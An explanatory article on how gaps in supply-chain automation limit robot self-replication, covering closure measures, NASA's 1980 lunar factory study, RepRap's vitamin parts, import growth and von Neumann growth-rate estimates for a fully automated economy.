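# Incomplete automation of supply chains as a limit on robot self-replication

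## What it means for robots to build robots, and what can be missing

Robot self-replication means robots making more robots, along with everything needed to build them, such as ore, steel, chips, factory buildings and electricity. It matters for economic growth because factories could make the robots that staff new plants, whereas today a firm that builds a plant must also find people to work in it. If robots could do all the work of industry, including making more robots, industrial output could be used to build more industry, and growth would compound. When automation of the supply chain is incomplete, robots can do most of this work, but some part, material or task still has to come from elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how much that slows the compounding, or whether it stops it.

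### What does the copying

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robot-run industry might grow, describes self-replication by a whole array of machines in a set of factories, and calls a single robot that assembles a copy of itself unlikely. Each machine in the array would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so they could reproduce only as a group. Many of them would look nothing like a person.

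The claim that robots build robots means little until one knows what the group of robots gets from outside. In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines, imagined a machine that picks the right parts from a sea of spares and joins them into a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study that sketched a self-replicating factory for the Moon, points out that the machine is given these parts, which are already fairly elaborate. In the extreme case, a robot might only have to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself. That robot reproduces in a sense, but whoever built the rest of the copy did nearly all the work.

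The *replication loop* is the full set of mines, plants, factories and robots that together produce more of themselves. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines it very broadly in an essay on when AI systems could carry on if every human died. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings to house the chips and power stations to run them.

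### One joint, traced back to the mine

The electric motors in a robot's joints spin fast but with little turning force, so each motor drives the limb through a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for force. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI. One type common in cramped joints is the strain wave gear, in which an oval plug turns inside a thin-walled metal cup with teeth on its outside. The plug bends the cup so that the cup's teeth mesh at two opposite points with those of a rigid ring around it. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup. If the ring has 202 teeth and the cup has 200, each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by only two teeth, so the motor has to turn a hundred times to turn the joint once.

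Few companies make these gears. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and newer Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive, and reports that making the gears depends on dedicated tooling and precise measuring equipment.

A thin ball bearing fits around the oval plug, which extends the supply chain to metallurgy. Most rolling bearings use a single type of steel, with about 1 percent carbon and 1.5 percent chromium. Bhadeshia's *Study guide*, an introduction to bearing steels, describes how this steel is processed. A mill first works the cast metal heavily to break up its structure and close its pores. Annealing softens it enough for machining. The bearing maker then hardens the machined part, typically by heating it to about 840°C, quenching it in oil or salt, and tempering it at about 160°C. Finally, the maker grinds and hones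 the part to size. The steel must contain less than ten parts per million of oxygen, because oxygen forms oxide particles where cracks start.

Making steel that clean requires specialized equipment. SKF's *Engineering Competence* recounts that until the late 1970s, "bearing quality" meant steel from an open-hearth process based on iron ore. Steel from electric arc furnaces could compete only after engineers developed ladle furnaces and vacuum degassing, which refine the metal after melting. The furnaces also depend on iron and chromium mines and on power stations.

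Somebody also has to make the grinding machine that finished the bearing. It is a machine tool, a powered machine for shaping metal. To build one, the loop needs bearings for its spindle, motors to drive its slides and chips for the computer that controls it. Making the chips requires a plant far more complicated than anything mentioned so far.

By this point the supply chain contains loops. Bearings are made with grinding machines that themselves contain bearings, and steel mills need motors made partly of steel. Such loops do no harm in an economy that already has some of everything, and a replication loop consists mostly of them. Problems arise when the loop depends on something it doesn't produce, such as rare earths for a motor's magnets that only another country refines, or a technician whom no robot can replace.

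### Doubling time

A loop's *doubling time* is the time it takes to double its output. If output grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*, then after *t* years it is e^(*gt*) times its starting level. It has doubled when *gt* equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the doubling time is 0.69/*g* years. That is roughly a decade at 7 percent a year and one year at 69 percent.

The difference becomes very large after repeated rounds of copying. Freitas and Gilbreath tabulate the growth of a 100-ton lunar factory that copies itself once a year, as does every copy. There would be 512 factories by the tenth working year and 524,288 by the twentieth. Forethought and Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) each estimate that fully automated industry on Earth would double in very roughly one year. Forethought also reports that the world's stock of robots last took six years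 to double.

When robots build robots, each doubling of output also doubles the demand for whatever they cannot make, unless the designs change. Even a few imported components per robot, a minor purchase for one factory, add up to a very large purchase for 524,288 factories.

### Closure

*Closure* is the share of its own inputs that a replicating system makes for itself. By Freitas and Gilbreath's test, a factory that cannot make every one of its own parts cannot fully replicate. They require closure in matter, energy and information (the ability to direct the whole process). A system that falls short in any of these has partial closure, and it reproduces only as long as someone supplies the rest.

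The parts list has to cover tools as well as components, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* stresses for a lunar factory. A machine added to fill one gap has parts of its own, and some of those may require yet another machine. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list eventually stops growing if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to produce it. If the average is half a new part, the additions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the original list's length, and the final list is twice as long as the original. At nine-tenths it is ten times as long, and at one or more the list never stops growing.

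Large industrial economies evidently meet the condition. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, cites the engineer George Friedman's argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, must be able to produce more factories, since they produced the existing ones. The factories of the whole world are a safer example, because so much machinery crosses borders. A single site can also carry out much of a supply chain. Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, limestone and coal, made its own iron, steel, glass and engines, and sent out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure for making automobiles. To replicate itself, though, River Rouge would also have had to make blast furnaces and lathes.

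People also worked in all of these factories. Freitas and Merkle count a manufacturing economy as self-replicating whether humans or machines control it. That definition is reasonable for asking whether machines can make all of their own parts, but less helpful for asking whether output can double every year, because the number of people doesn't double every year.

Closure also depends on whether it is measured by mass, types of part, cost or labour. A loop that makes everything in a humanoid robot except the computing and control hardware is very nearly closed by mass and perhaps 85 to 90 percent closed by cost, going by McKinsey's breakdown of a humanoid's parts. Yet it cannot finish one working robot without imports. Engineers call such small but indispensable imports "vitamin parts", by analogy with the vitamin C that humans must eat because their bodies cannot make it. Chips are the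 usual example, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

### Missing parts and missing labour

A *non-reproducible input* is anything a loop needs but cannot make, and whose supply is fixed or grows slowly. A magnet or an hour of human labour can be one. *Residual tasks* are the jobs in a loop that still need a person after everything else is automated.

Parts can be shipped and stockpiled, so a loop with no chip plant can run for a year on a warehouse full of chips. Labour can't be stored, and much of it has to be done on site. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile. Robots might do 99 percent of the work there, but if the last 1 percent needs a person, that person has to be at the mine. Lee sees such jobs across the economy, from telephone poles to crawl spaces,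 and is unsure whether they would require millions of people or far more. But people are more versatile than parts. A worker whose job has gone to a robot can often learn one of the jobs that remain, whereas surplus steel bars can't make up for a shortage of magnets.

The scheme of matter, energy and information covers only some of what can be missing. An operator on Earth who steers a lunar robot fills a gap in information closure, and nothing material is missing. But a person who climbs a pole to replace a cable supplies both know-how and manual labor.

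From far down the supply chain, it can be hard to tell whether a missing part is the result of a residual task further up. A robot maker may be unable to get chips because the chip plant has every machine it needs but too few people who know how to run them. In that case, a new factory alone would not fix the shortage. Lee asks how long the rest of humanity would take to restart the world's chip plants if their employees vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, and thinks it could quite possibly take decades. Cotra replies that AI systems could train on the employees' unwritten knowledge beforehand, or recover it by trial and error.

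### Limits on the level of output and limits on its growth

How the outside supply changes over time matters as much as what it consists of. Some inputs are practically fixed, such as the human workforce, which changes little over a decade compared with something that doubles every year. Other inputs grow, but more slowly than the loop otherwise could.

The supply of reducers grows slowly, which could be mistaken for a fixed limit. Denain and Rivière calculate that present suppliers could equip about 500,000 humanoids a year if all their output went to humanoids. Roughly 16,000 humanoids were built in 2025. An input's *headroom* is the multiple by which robot output can grow before it uses the input's entire supply. For reducers, this is about 30, or not quite five doublings. But reducer production can also grow. Denain and Rivière treat a doubling by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as reasonable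 minimums, and find a 10- to 30-fold expansion plausible if demand surges.

A fixed input limits the *level* of output, which can grow at full speed until it reaches that limit and then stops growing. If the input grows slowly, output can keep rising indefinitely, but its *growth rate* is limited to that of the input once all the available input is in use. Suppose a loop can double its output every year, starts with enough of some input to support eight times its initial output, and always uses the same amount of that input per unit of output. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

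| Case | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Input fixed | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Input grows 5% a year | 2 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Nothing missing, but the loop doubles only every two years | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 32 |

Output alone doesn't distinguish the top three cases for the first three years. After that, the loop with the slowly growing input goes from doubling every year to doubling about every 14 years. The bottom row shows a different kind of growth limit. Robots can make everything the loop needs, but some of it takes a long time, such as factories that need two years to build. This loop grows slowly at first, but by year ten it is well ahead of both loops with a missing input. Forethought raises a related possibility, that one type of machine or infrastructure gets cheaper more slowly than the rest and lengthens the doubling time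 for the whole loop.

These definitions don't settle what a small gap in automation would do in practice, and views differ. One view is that even a small gap is enough to stop compounding growth. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls this possibility the weakest point in his own case for explosive technological progress. Automating 99 percent of what progress requires might be very different from automating everything, because the last 1 percent could hold back the rest. The other view is that a small gap won't limit growth until later, by which time someone can close it. Binder calculates that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 can move to that task, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more of them. Binder expects that engineers will probably have automated that task by then too.

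## Closure in engineering designs for self-replicating factories

Most engineering work on closure concerns the Moon, where any part that a factory cannot make has to arrive by rocket. On Earth the same part might come by truck at a different cost, but engineers can count made and imported parts in the same way.

Freitas and Merkle describe a 1979 NASA working group that compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, each starting with 100 tons of machinery. An ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, while one that first built more factories would need less than 20. Freitas and Merkle also report that the leaders of NASA's 1980 summer study nevertheless preferred to avoid full self-replication. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, came in the third week and insisted on it, and four participants split off to work on replicating factories.

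### The 100-ton seed

*Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study's proceedings, describes a 100-ton "seed" that unfolds on the lunar surface into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt soil into basalt slabs for the disc to stand on, and mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it. Inside the disc, a chemical sector separates the soil into elements, a fabrication sector turns the elements into parts, and an assembly sector joins the parts into machines that extend the disc at its edge. A central computer directs the work under a roof of solar cells, and radio beacons guide the mobile robots.

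The team chose the study's two best-known numbers in advance: a seed mass of 100 tons and a replication time of one working year. It picked 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and its own estimates for the pieces of the seed add up to between 63 and 146 tons. The replication time was a trial value. Each working year takes two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory spends half its time in the dark, so the doubling time is two calendar years.

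The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

### Materials and the price of the last few percent

The study distinguishes three kinds of closure. A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of thing it needs, quantitative closure if it can make enough of each, and throughput closure if it can make them fast enough.

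*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix on the Lunar Manufacturing Facility, starts its list of materials with the elements in the machinery, then keeps adding the chemicals needed to extract them. Chips, for example, need traces of very pure boron. Purifying boron takes chlorine, so chlorine is on the list, as are the sulphuric acid and calcium chloride used in other steps. The final list has 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 further process chemicals.

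Keeping the list short meant giving up some good methods. Chemical plants on Earth make nitric acid with a platinum catalyst, but platinum is too rare in lunar soil. The appendix suggests passing nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark instead, which converts 2.5 percent of the gas at best.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) turn quantitative closure into a calculation. An element's extraction ratio is the mass of soil the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of machinery:

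R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemistry recovers, set at 93 percent. Suppose the machinery is 30 percent aluminium and 1 percent copper. Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminium but contains only 14 parts per million of copper. Each kilogram of machinery then requires about 5 kilograms of soil for its aluminium and about 750 for its copper. The same soil can supply every element, so the total depends on the element that requires the most soil. If the other elements are common, a factory that imports its copper digs about 1/150 as much soil and is still 99 percent closed by mass.

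The same pattern appears in the three lists of elements that Freitas and Zachary tested. The factory would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to make all 84 elements that American industry uses. A shorter list of 28 elements would require 1,631 kilograms, and the lunar factory's own 18 elements would require 45. In each case, however, the first 90 percent of the mass needs only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* estimates that copying a factory that makes all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years.

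Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may well be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent closure and import the rest. Where importing is impossible, designers have to build the machines from local materials. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) takes this approach, favouring common rock-forming minerals and simple designs, with asteroid material to make up any shortfall.

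The study also cites a closure figure of 90 to 96 percent, but this comes from earlier work on space factories that did not copy themselves, so it is not an estimate for the lunar factory.

### Parts, and the sector that did the least explaining

The argument for parts is weaker. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, says that a rigorous proof would need a list of every screw, spring and washer in the seed, which would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. The team instead assumed that the seed has a million parts, based on an average weight of 0.1 kilogram, and that these come in perhaps a thousand kinds. It then checked whether a few processes could make the usual classes of part, such as bolts, shafts and gaskets. It kept four of some 300 widely used fabrication techniques: plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining.

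The required throughput looks demanding but possible. A casting robot that makes moulds for 100 parts at a time would have to finish a batch every 52 minutes, all year, which is about one mould every 30 seconds.

The seed includes equipment for making electronics. The main table allots 3,000 kilograms to it and the fabrication appendix allots 7,000, but both leave the design to a separate paper by Zachary. The chemists did list the reagents for making chips. But the study gives little more than a weight for electronics production, the hardest part of the factory, so its claim of full closure depends heavily on a sector it did not design.

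In *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA report that fed into the summer study, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) argued from logic that closure is possible. If every existing machine were taken apart, there would be a finite number of kinds of part. Making those parts takes a finite number of operations, which a finite number of machines can carry out. They concluded that some finite set of machines can make all machines, including those in the set.

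This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the set must be, since all the machinery on Earth is also a finite set. A designer wants to know whether the set fits into 100 tons, and *Feasibility* concedes that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

A factory that never stops copying itself makes nothing else, so von Tiesenhausen and Darbro considered plans in which each factory builds three copies and then switches to useful goods. If each factory builds all three at once, there are 40 factories after three generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). If it builds them one after another, there are 326 after nine rounds, compared with 512 if no factory ever stopped copying. Under this second plan, the number of factories still grows about 1.84-fold per round, which is close to doubling.

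### What RepRap cannot print

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer whose name is short for "replicating rapid prototyper", is a small and familiar case of partial closure. It builds objects from layers of melted plastic, including the plastic parts of another RepRap. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, the engineer Alex Ellery lists the parts it cannot make: the threaded metal rods that keep the frame rigid, the fasteners, the electric motors, the sensors, and the electronics, including the computer. These parts are RepRap's vitamins, and a person has to supply them and assemble the printer.

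Ellery starts with the motor, because most other machine tools are arrangements of motors. The first version, made with printed plastic parts, had too much friction between the rough printed layers. A metal version turned, but its heat-driven wires could cycle only about once per second. Ellery then went back to an ordinary electric motor and printed the steel layers of its core, but the struts joining them would let unwanted currents circulate. The design uses wire coils instead of permanent magnets because lunar soil has too little of the rare earths that strong magnets need.

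According to Ellery, a modern chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 complex processes, which rules it out for a small self-replicating system. Ellery considers relays and vacuum tubes instead. A self-replicating system can often close a gap by using an older technology, although a robot controlled by vacuum tubes may not be very capable.

Other designers supply the chips from Earth instead of having the factory make them. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that makes its own mechanical parts and carries spare sets of electronics for its descendants.

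### How imports grow with the factory

If a fraction *v* of each new ton of plant has to come from outside, each imported ton supports 1/*v* tons of new plant. At 4 percent, that is 25 tons, a large saving on freight. But a factory that grows from mass M₀ to mass M imports *v*(M − M₀), so each doubling requires twice the imports of the previous one.

The table follows a 100-ton seed through ten doublings.

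| Doubling | Plant at the end (tons) | Imports during this doubling, at 4% (tons) | Total imports so far, at 4% (tons) | Total imports so far, at 1% (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5th | 3,200 | 64 | 124 | 31 |
| 6th | 6,400 | 128 | 252 | 63 |
| 10th | 102,400 | 2,048 | 4,092 | 1,023 |

The 4,092 tons of imports are 4 percent of the 102,300 tons that would have been needed to ship the whole plant from Earth. They are also about 41 times the mass of the seed, and half of that tonnage is needed in the last doubling. From the sixth doubling on, each doubling requires a delivery heavier than the original factory. These figures exclude replacements for imported parts that wear out.

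If a factory still needs some imports, better closure only delays the point at which they limit growth. Cutting the imported share *v* from 4 percent to 1 percent divides every shipment by four, but two more doublings of output bring shipments back to their earlier size. If output doubles yearly, that takes two years. Once deliveries stop keeping up, the supply of imports sets the pace of growth. Somebody also has to pay for the imports.

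A stockpile of vitamins, the parts that robots can't make themselves, can sustain replication for a while. In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), a single probe brings enough vitamins for 3,000 replicating robots, each made 95 to 99 percent from the asteroid. This counts in the paper as 100 percent closure until the vitamins run out. Starting from one robot, the supply allows between 11 and 12 doublings, which may be enough to rebuild one asteroid.

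### One set of machines, several scores

All of this arithmetic uses mass, because rockets charge by mass. As with the parts of a humanoid robot, other measures give different answers.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lists a starter set of about 7.7 tons for lunar industry. It consists of a power station and 20 machines: excavators, chemical plants, a metals refinery, a solar cell maker, 3D printers and humanoid assembly robots. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the total. Suppose a lunar loop could make everything in this set except the electronics. The masses below come from the paper, but the part counts and prices are invented for illustration.

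| What one counts | Assumption | Share the loop makes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | None needed | 95% |
| Parts, with each electronics box as one part | 200 mechanical parts and one box per machine | 99.5% |
| Parts, with every component in the box | 300 components per box | 40% |
| Value | Electronics at $1,000 a kilogram, the rest at $50 | 48% |
| Labour in assembly | People on Earth steer all the assembly robots | 0% |
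| Working machines without imports | Each machine needs its electronics | 0 of 20 |

Mass is the right measure for estimating a freight bill and value for an import bill, while the labour score helps estimate how many people the loop will need as it grows. A figure from one row can mislead when used in an argument about another. For example, a factory described as "95 percent closed" could still need people for 5 percent of its work or for all of it.

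A design's degree of closure also depends on what one counts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) works through the example of a plant that makes 100 tons of goods a year for a settlement, meeting all of its demand for finished products. The plant still imports 10 tons a year of process materials and about 6 tons of other support. The settlement is therefore fully closed in finished products, while its continuing imports have fallen by 84 percent by mass.

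Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes a score that divides the complexity of the whole system by the complexity of the parts it receives, or of the most complex part if they vary widely. A bacterium, which builds itself from small molecules, might score in the millions. Supplying a robot with a finished microprocessor lowers its score sharply, however little the chip weighs. Chirikjian still recommends importing such parts, both for practicality and for safety, since machines that depend on deliveries cannot multiply out of control.

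### Closing the loop over several generations

A chip plant would be far too large for a 100-ton factory but a minor part of a 100,000-ton one. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs around 35,000 times as much as the chips it contains. A small seed factory has to copy every one of its machines, while a large industry can build one chip plant to supply all its other sites.

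Metzger and colleagues propose landing on the Moon a set of machines that cannot reproduce itself, and having each generation of equipment make a more capable one. The second generation is worse than the first, though, because it is made of crude alloys smelted from lunar soil, and the model assumes its machines are 2.5 times as heavy to compensate. Earth supplies its electronics in finished boxes. By the third generation, the lunar industry builds its own circuit boards and imports only the chips and a few other components. The fourth builds lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, the fifth makes chips, and the sixth makes everything. The local share of electronics rises from 90 percent in the third generation to 95, 99 and 100 percent in the next three.

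"Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization" gives several reasons for starting with partial closure on the Moon and working toward full closure. A small first shipment is cheaper, and a young industry has time to find methods that suit the Moon. Engineers on Earth already know how to make everything, so the lunar industry would repeat two or three centuries of industrial history without reinventing it. The main reason to reach full closure is that stopping short of it gets too expensive. In the faster version of the paper's model, industry reaches as much as 40,000 tons, with up to 100,000 humanoid robots, after 41 tons of deliveries. If electronics stayed at 5 percent of that mass and all came from Earth, they would weigh about 2,000 tons. A slower version, which holds back growth until the loop is closed, needs only 12 tons of deliveries and ends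 with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots.

The model's estimates depend heavily on its assumptions. Commercial metal and plastic printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, while the model's main cases use 0.5. At those printers' speeds, a generation could take as long as 10 years instead of two, although Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts to save time. If the robots take three times as long to assemble parts, the mass to be landed rises to about 83 tons, unless the project accepts a slower schedule.

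A more serious weakness is that the model does not show that the loop will close. The rising shares of locally made electronics are targets that its designers entered as inputs. They reasonably say that growth could slow if industry misses these targets, but the whole case for a cheap start depends on a lunar chip industry appearing on time. The cost estimate also leaves out technology development and the wages of the operators on Earth whom the early robots need. Still, the proposal treats closure as something that can rise with growth, and this idea also applies on Earth. The growth that raises the import bill of a loop at 95 percent closure also makes the loop large enough to take on the missing industries.

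### What engineers have built

The summer study proposed a demonstration programme in four phases. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied subassemblies, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, the robot would also make other useful products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so it would also have to build the machines that make its parts. In the fourth, it would start from ore and soil.

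NASA did not fund the plan. Frosch left with the change of administration in 1981, and according to Freitas and Merkle, von Tiesenhausen submitted a follow-up proposal that seems to have come to nothing. Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reports that General Dynamics, a defence contractor, later completed preliminary design and modelling work on a self-replicating system.

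Existing self-replicating robots are mostly at the first phase. Chirikjian gives the physical replicators built by 2022 complexity scores in the tens or hundreds. They assemble copies from a few elaborate modules, whose motors, sensors and processors came from large factories. Unlike these robots, RepRap makes parts from raw plastic, but its owner has to assemble them.

Commercial factories have pursued labour closure with more success than parts closure. In 1980 Japan's Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make other robots. Freitas and Zachary report that the company expected $70 million of output in the first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million within five years with 200, less than a tenth of the usual workforce for that output. But robot-making is a late stage of the replication loop, and a plant like this can run with few people while thousands work in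 the mines, mills and chip plants that supply it.

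## How fast a fully automated industrial economy could grow

The growth rate of a fully automated economy is the baseline for judging how much a missing part or worker would slow the whole replication loop. Economic theory suggests that this rate would be very high. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate by itself, whereas automating research alone might not. Estimating the rate requires data on what industries buy from one another.

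### Input-output tables

An *input-output table* lists what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of its output. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In Binder's example, the entry for aluminium smelting might record electricity, ore and machining, while the entry for aircraft manufacturing records aluminium. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to build the tables, most recently for 2017. The entries are in dollars because nobody could track millions of products in tons and kilowatt-hours. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

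The method has had some success at forecasting. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But that economy was growing far more slowly than a replication loop would.

In a closed economy where nobody consumes anything, output has three uses. Industries use some of it up in making other goods, like the steel that goes into a car. Some replaces equipment that has worn out, and the rest becomes new equipment. For every good, then:

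output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn capital + new capital

Only the output used to add capital makes the economy bigger, and today that share is small. Binder writes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of their investment replaces worn-out capital. With robots to staff new factories, almost all output could go into expansion.

### The von Neumann growth rate

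In the simplest loop, the only good is a solar panel. Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules of energy to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. If all the energy goes into making panels and no other input is scarce, the stock of panels grows at 10 percent a day and doubles in about a week. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* treats this payback time as a limit on how fast any economy that runs on such panels can grow.

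With two goods, each may be needed to make the other. The following recipes are invented for illustration.

| To make one unit a year of | Metal used up | Machines used up | Machines tied up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Machines | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The machines used up become parts of other machines. The machines tied up stay in the plant and wear out slowly.

Let *x* be yearly metal output and *y* yearly machine output. All the metal goes into making metal and machines:

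x = 0.2x + 0.4y

This gives 0.8x = 0.4y, so metal output has to be half of machine output. The stock of installed machines is 1.0x + 0.5y, which comes to exactly *y* when x = 0.5y. If that stock grows at a yearly rate *g* and wears out at a rate *d*, the balance for machines is:

y = 0.1y + (g + d)y

So *g* + *d* = 0.9. If a fifth of the machines wear out each year, *d* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.7, and the doubling time is 0.69/0.7, or about one year.

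This is the economy's *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which it can expand if all its output goes back into production. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) states the general problem as finding the largest growth factor at which the output of every good covers what all the production processes will need as inputs in the next round. The good in shortest supply limits the growth rate. In the example, extra metal would pile up until there were more machines to use it.

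The growth rate depends heavily on how much equipment is needed for production. If metal plants needed twice as many machines, perhaps because the ore had become poorer, the stock would be 1.5*y* instead of *y*. Then *g* + *d* would fall to 0.6 and *g* to 0.4, and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

For hundreds of industries, *x* becomes a list of outputs and the recipes become tables of numbers, or matrices. Let *A* be the inputs used up per unit of output, *D* the yearly replacement of worn capital, and *K* the capital tied up. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the balance is:

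x = Ax + Dx + gKx, or (I − A − D)x = gKx

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem. For most lists of outputs, no value of *g* works, because some goods pile up while others run short. But if every industry depends on every other, directly or through its suppliers, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees one mix in which all outputs are positive and growth is balanced. Its *g* is the von Neumann growth rate.

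*Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory* (Tarasova and Tarasov, 2017) gets the same rate from a different matrix, which gives the total capital needed to produce a unit of final output, including suppliers' capital. The growth rate is 1 divided by this matrix's largest eigenvalue. In the two-good example, before subtracting wear, the eigenvalue is 1.11, so the growth rate is 1/1.11, or 0.9, as before.

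An economy can grow only if it produces more than it uses up as inputs. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) states this condition as the Hawkins–Simon theorem, which requires the largest eigenvalue of *A* to be less than 1. Freitas and Gilbreath's condition for a finite parts list follows the same reasoning.

### Binder's estimate

Binder computes this rate for 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts underlying the essay. The capital totals about $34 trillion and includes roads, water systems and public power stations as well as private plant.

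Binder first treats labour as free. If plants ran as they do now, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year, for a doubling time of 1.1 years. But many plants stand idle at night or at weekends, so running them longer would get more output from the same equipment. If plants were staffed round the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, the rate would rise to 0.85. The Census Bureau calls this emergency use. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the rate would be 1.38. Binder expects a robot economy to grow at a rate between 0.85 and 1.38.

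Binder next accounts for the cost of robots and computers by having each industry buy them in proportion to its payroll. A $30,000 robot body that works almost continuously replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each, or roughly ten cents of robot per dollar of yearly wages. The AI systems that control the robots and those that replace office workers run in data centres. An eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power and cooling, and replaces about 130 workers, or about five cents of computing equipment per dollar of yearly wages.

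Including these purchases lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56 at today's hours, and from 0.85 to 0.79 in emergency use. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the rates would be 0.33 and 0.46. That would cut growth by about 40 percent and lengthen the doubling time at today's hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years, though the Binder essay describes the effect of such a tenfold increase as not significant.

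The computing estimate is also very uncertain. It relies on philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computation would match a human brain, which has a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase may well fall short of the top of that range. But software built for one job can often do it with much less computation than a brain-sized system would need.

The table shows how Binder's growth rate falls as further costs are added. Each row includes the ones above it.

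| Included in the calculation | Today's hours | Emergency use | All 168 hours | Doubling time in emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Twice the capital in mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

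Wear is a smaller uncertainty. Binder assumes that equipment ages at the same yearly rate no matter how heavily it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be 2.5 percentage points lower and the rate for all 168 hours about 9 points lower.

### Energy, delays and consumption

As the economy grows, mining companies have to use poorer deposits, where each ton of metal takes more equipment. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. This lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

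Energy matters more, because building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the world's oil. For a fully electrified economy in emergency use, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.45 per year with solar panels and four-hour batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power, both at projected 2030 costs. The table's third row gives 0.70 for the same hours. If the loop has to give up fossil fuels, the table is therefore too optimistic, and the doubling time is about a year and a half before any delays.

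Construction delays cost more in a fast-growing economy. In the two-good example, suppose a machine enters service half a year after it leaves the workshop. The machines that start work today were made when output was smaller by a factor of e^(0.5g). The balance changes from g + d = 0.9 to:

(g + d) × e^(0.5g) = 0.9

With *d* at 0.2, *g* falls from 0.7 to about 0.5, and the doubling time rises from one year to 1.4 years. Doubling the delay from six months to a year lowers *g* only to about 0.4, because a delay reduces growth less when the economy is growing more slowly.

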